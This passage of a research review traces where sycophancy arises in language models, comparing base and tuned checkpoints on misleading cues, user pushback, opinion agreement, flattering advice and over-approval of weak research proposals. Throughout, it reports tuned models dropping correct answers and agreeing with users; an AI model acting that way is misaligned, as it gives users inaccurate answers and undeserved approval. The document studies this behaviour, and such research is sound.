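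For cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue, the study counts how often it switched to the cue's answer when given the cue and how often it stayed correct. The table shows the percentage that switched, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 49.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6 | 64.7 |
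| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4 | 23.6 |

Four of the base models rarely followed the cues. Qwen's base model followed them more often than its instruct version did, possibly because Qwen's developers had used earlier instruct models to filter and write some of its pretraining text. The other four base models also produced only about 1,400 to 4,000 usable cases each, while their instruct versions each produced more than 11,000.

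To find out whether the base models registered the cues without acting on them, Gupta and colleagues looked at activity inside the networks. They calculated the direction

d = (μ_switched − μ_held) / ‖μ_switched − μ_held‖,

where the two averages describe the network's state on questions where the model switched and questions where it held its answer. If this direction captures the effect of a cue, it should also separate the two kinds of question in a dataset that the team didn't use to calculate it. In the instruct models, it ranked a switched question above a held one 69% to 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. Subtracting the direction from the network's activity also corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused.

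The base models switched answers too rarely for this calculation, so the team sorted their activity by whether the instruct version had switched on each question. Except in Qwen, adding the cue to the questions improved the ranking by only 1 to 9 percentage points. The team concludes that tuning strengthens the direction three- to fivefold. The comparison may be unfair to the base models, because they might give in on different questions from their instruct versions. They also responded internally to one kind of cue, the user's suggested answer, which improved the ranking by 17 points.

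For OLMo 2, the team could compare the training stages. Among questions the model had answered correctly without the cue, the share where its answer switched rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. By then, the internal direction separated the questions almost as well as it did in the final model. This is strong evidence about when the change happens, but it comes from a single model.

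Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that tuned models may just make more use of everything in the prompt. Instruction fine-tuning rewards this, since the prompt describes the task. The cues in the tests are always wrong, but in ordinary use a suggestion or a solved example often helps. More frequent switching could therefore be a side effect of a useful change.

### Influence and confidence

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that counting switched answers mixes two things: how strongly a suggestion influences a model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when they disagree. The team defines a model's lead as

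gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

and the push as the amount by which a suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested one 0.2, a gap of 0.92 in natural log probability. Its tuned version gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.55. If the suggestion reduces each gap by 2, it changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, even though it influenced both equally.

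Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a suggested answer. When the suggestion came before the question, it influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking of sources but made the gaps between answers about two to twenty times as large, so the tuned models switched answers less often than their base models.

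This conflicts with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose base models hardly ever switched. Differences in the prompts and the rules for discarding answers may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues also tested their base models with the chat format, which neither created nor removed the effect.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports the idea that tuning strengthens something already present in the base model. It compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and finds the mechanism for agreeing with a stated opinion in both. Post-training amplified the parts of the network that carry the opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

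Pushback after an answer had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Tülu 3 dropped its answers most often just after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after preference training. OLMo 2 dropped its answers more often after each stage of training.

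Tuning seems to have created this behaviour, or at least greatly strengthened it. The base models gave a valid letter in both turns, so a failure to answer can't explain why they kept their answers. The behaviour is also harder to defend as good use of context, because the user's reply contains no argument or alternative answer. The test covers only single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, and models that explain their reasoning might behave differently.

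### Agreement at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in longer answers from SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In the first test, they asked mathematical and medical questions and then argued against the model's correct answers. In the second, they described a user's opinions and asked which side of a debate the model supported, so 50% would be neutral. In the third, they asked for personal advice and checked whether the answer flattered the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table shows percentages averaged over the three models.

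| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

In these models, most of the increase in sycophancy in the second and third tests came before preference training, which researchers have often blamed because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Supervised fine-tuning may not be the only cause, however. SmolLM3's agreement with opinions rose mainly during an extra stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Also, models that had already had preference training wrote much of the supervised data, and may have passed on their sycophancy through it.

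The first row seems to contradict the finding that base models withstand pushback, but this test used more persuasive rebuttals, some with explanations and citations, and the models wrote free-form answers. A base model may also get a question right once and wrong the next time for reasons unrelated to the user. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers but note that the model judges may still have made errors.

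Supervised training can also make a model less agreeable, given suitable examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes training four Flan-PaLM models further on a mixture with five specially generated examples for every ordinary instruction example. The models became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to match the user's opinion.

### Judging research proposals

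Instruction tuning made almost no difference to one kind of poor judgement. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether proposed machine-learning experiments could properly test their hypotheses. They extracted 1,099 proposals, without the results, from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They classed 641 as sound and 458 as weak, based on the reviewers' soundness scores.

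Twelve released models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have noticed problems that the proposals didn't reveal. But experts who saw only the proposals relabelled 327 of them, and the models still approved 64.8% of those the experts considered weak.

Ho and colleagues suspected that tuning had made the models too agreeable, so they compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They also tried a stricter prompt with instructions to reject any proposal that lacked clear evidence.

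| Version and prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Base, standard | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Instruct, standard | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| Base, strict | 98.7% | 3.4% |
| Instruct, strict | 89.3% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the two versions were almost equally over-optimistic. The base model showed this bias when asked for a judgement, so tuning wasn't needed to reveal it either. With the strict prompt, both versions rejected most proposals, weak or sound. The base model rejected 98.7% of the weak proposals and 96.6% of the sound ones, so it barely told them apart. The instruct version did slightly better, rejecting 89.3% of the weak proposals and 82.8% of the sound ones.

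This comparison covers only one model family, which may be unusual. Of the base models in the July study, only an earlier Qwen model often followed misleading cues, and its pretraining text included material written by instruct models. If Qwen3.5's pretraining text did too, its base version may have learned an assistant's optimism before instruction tuning.
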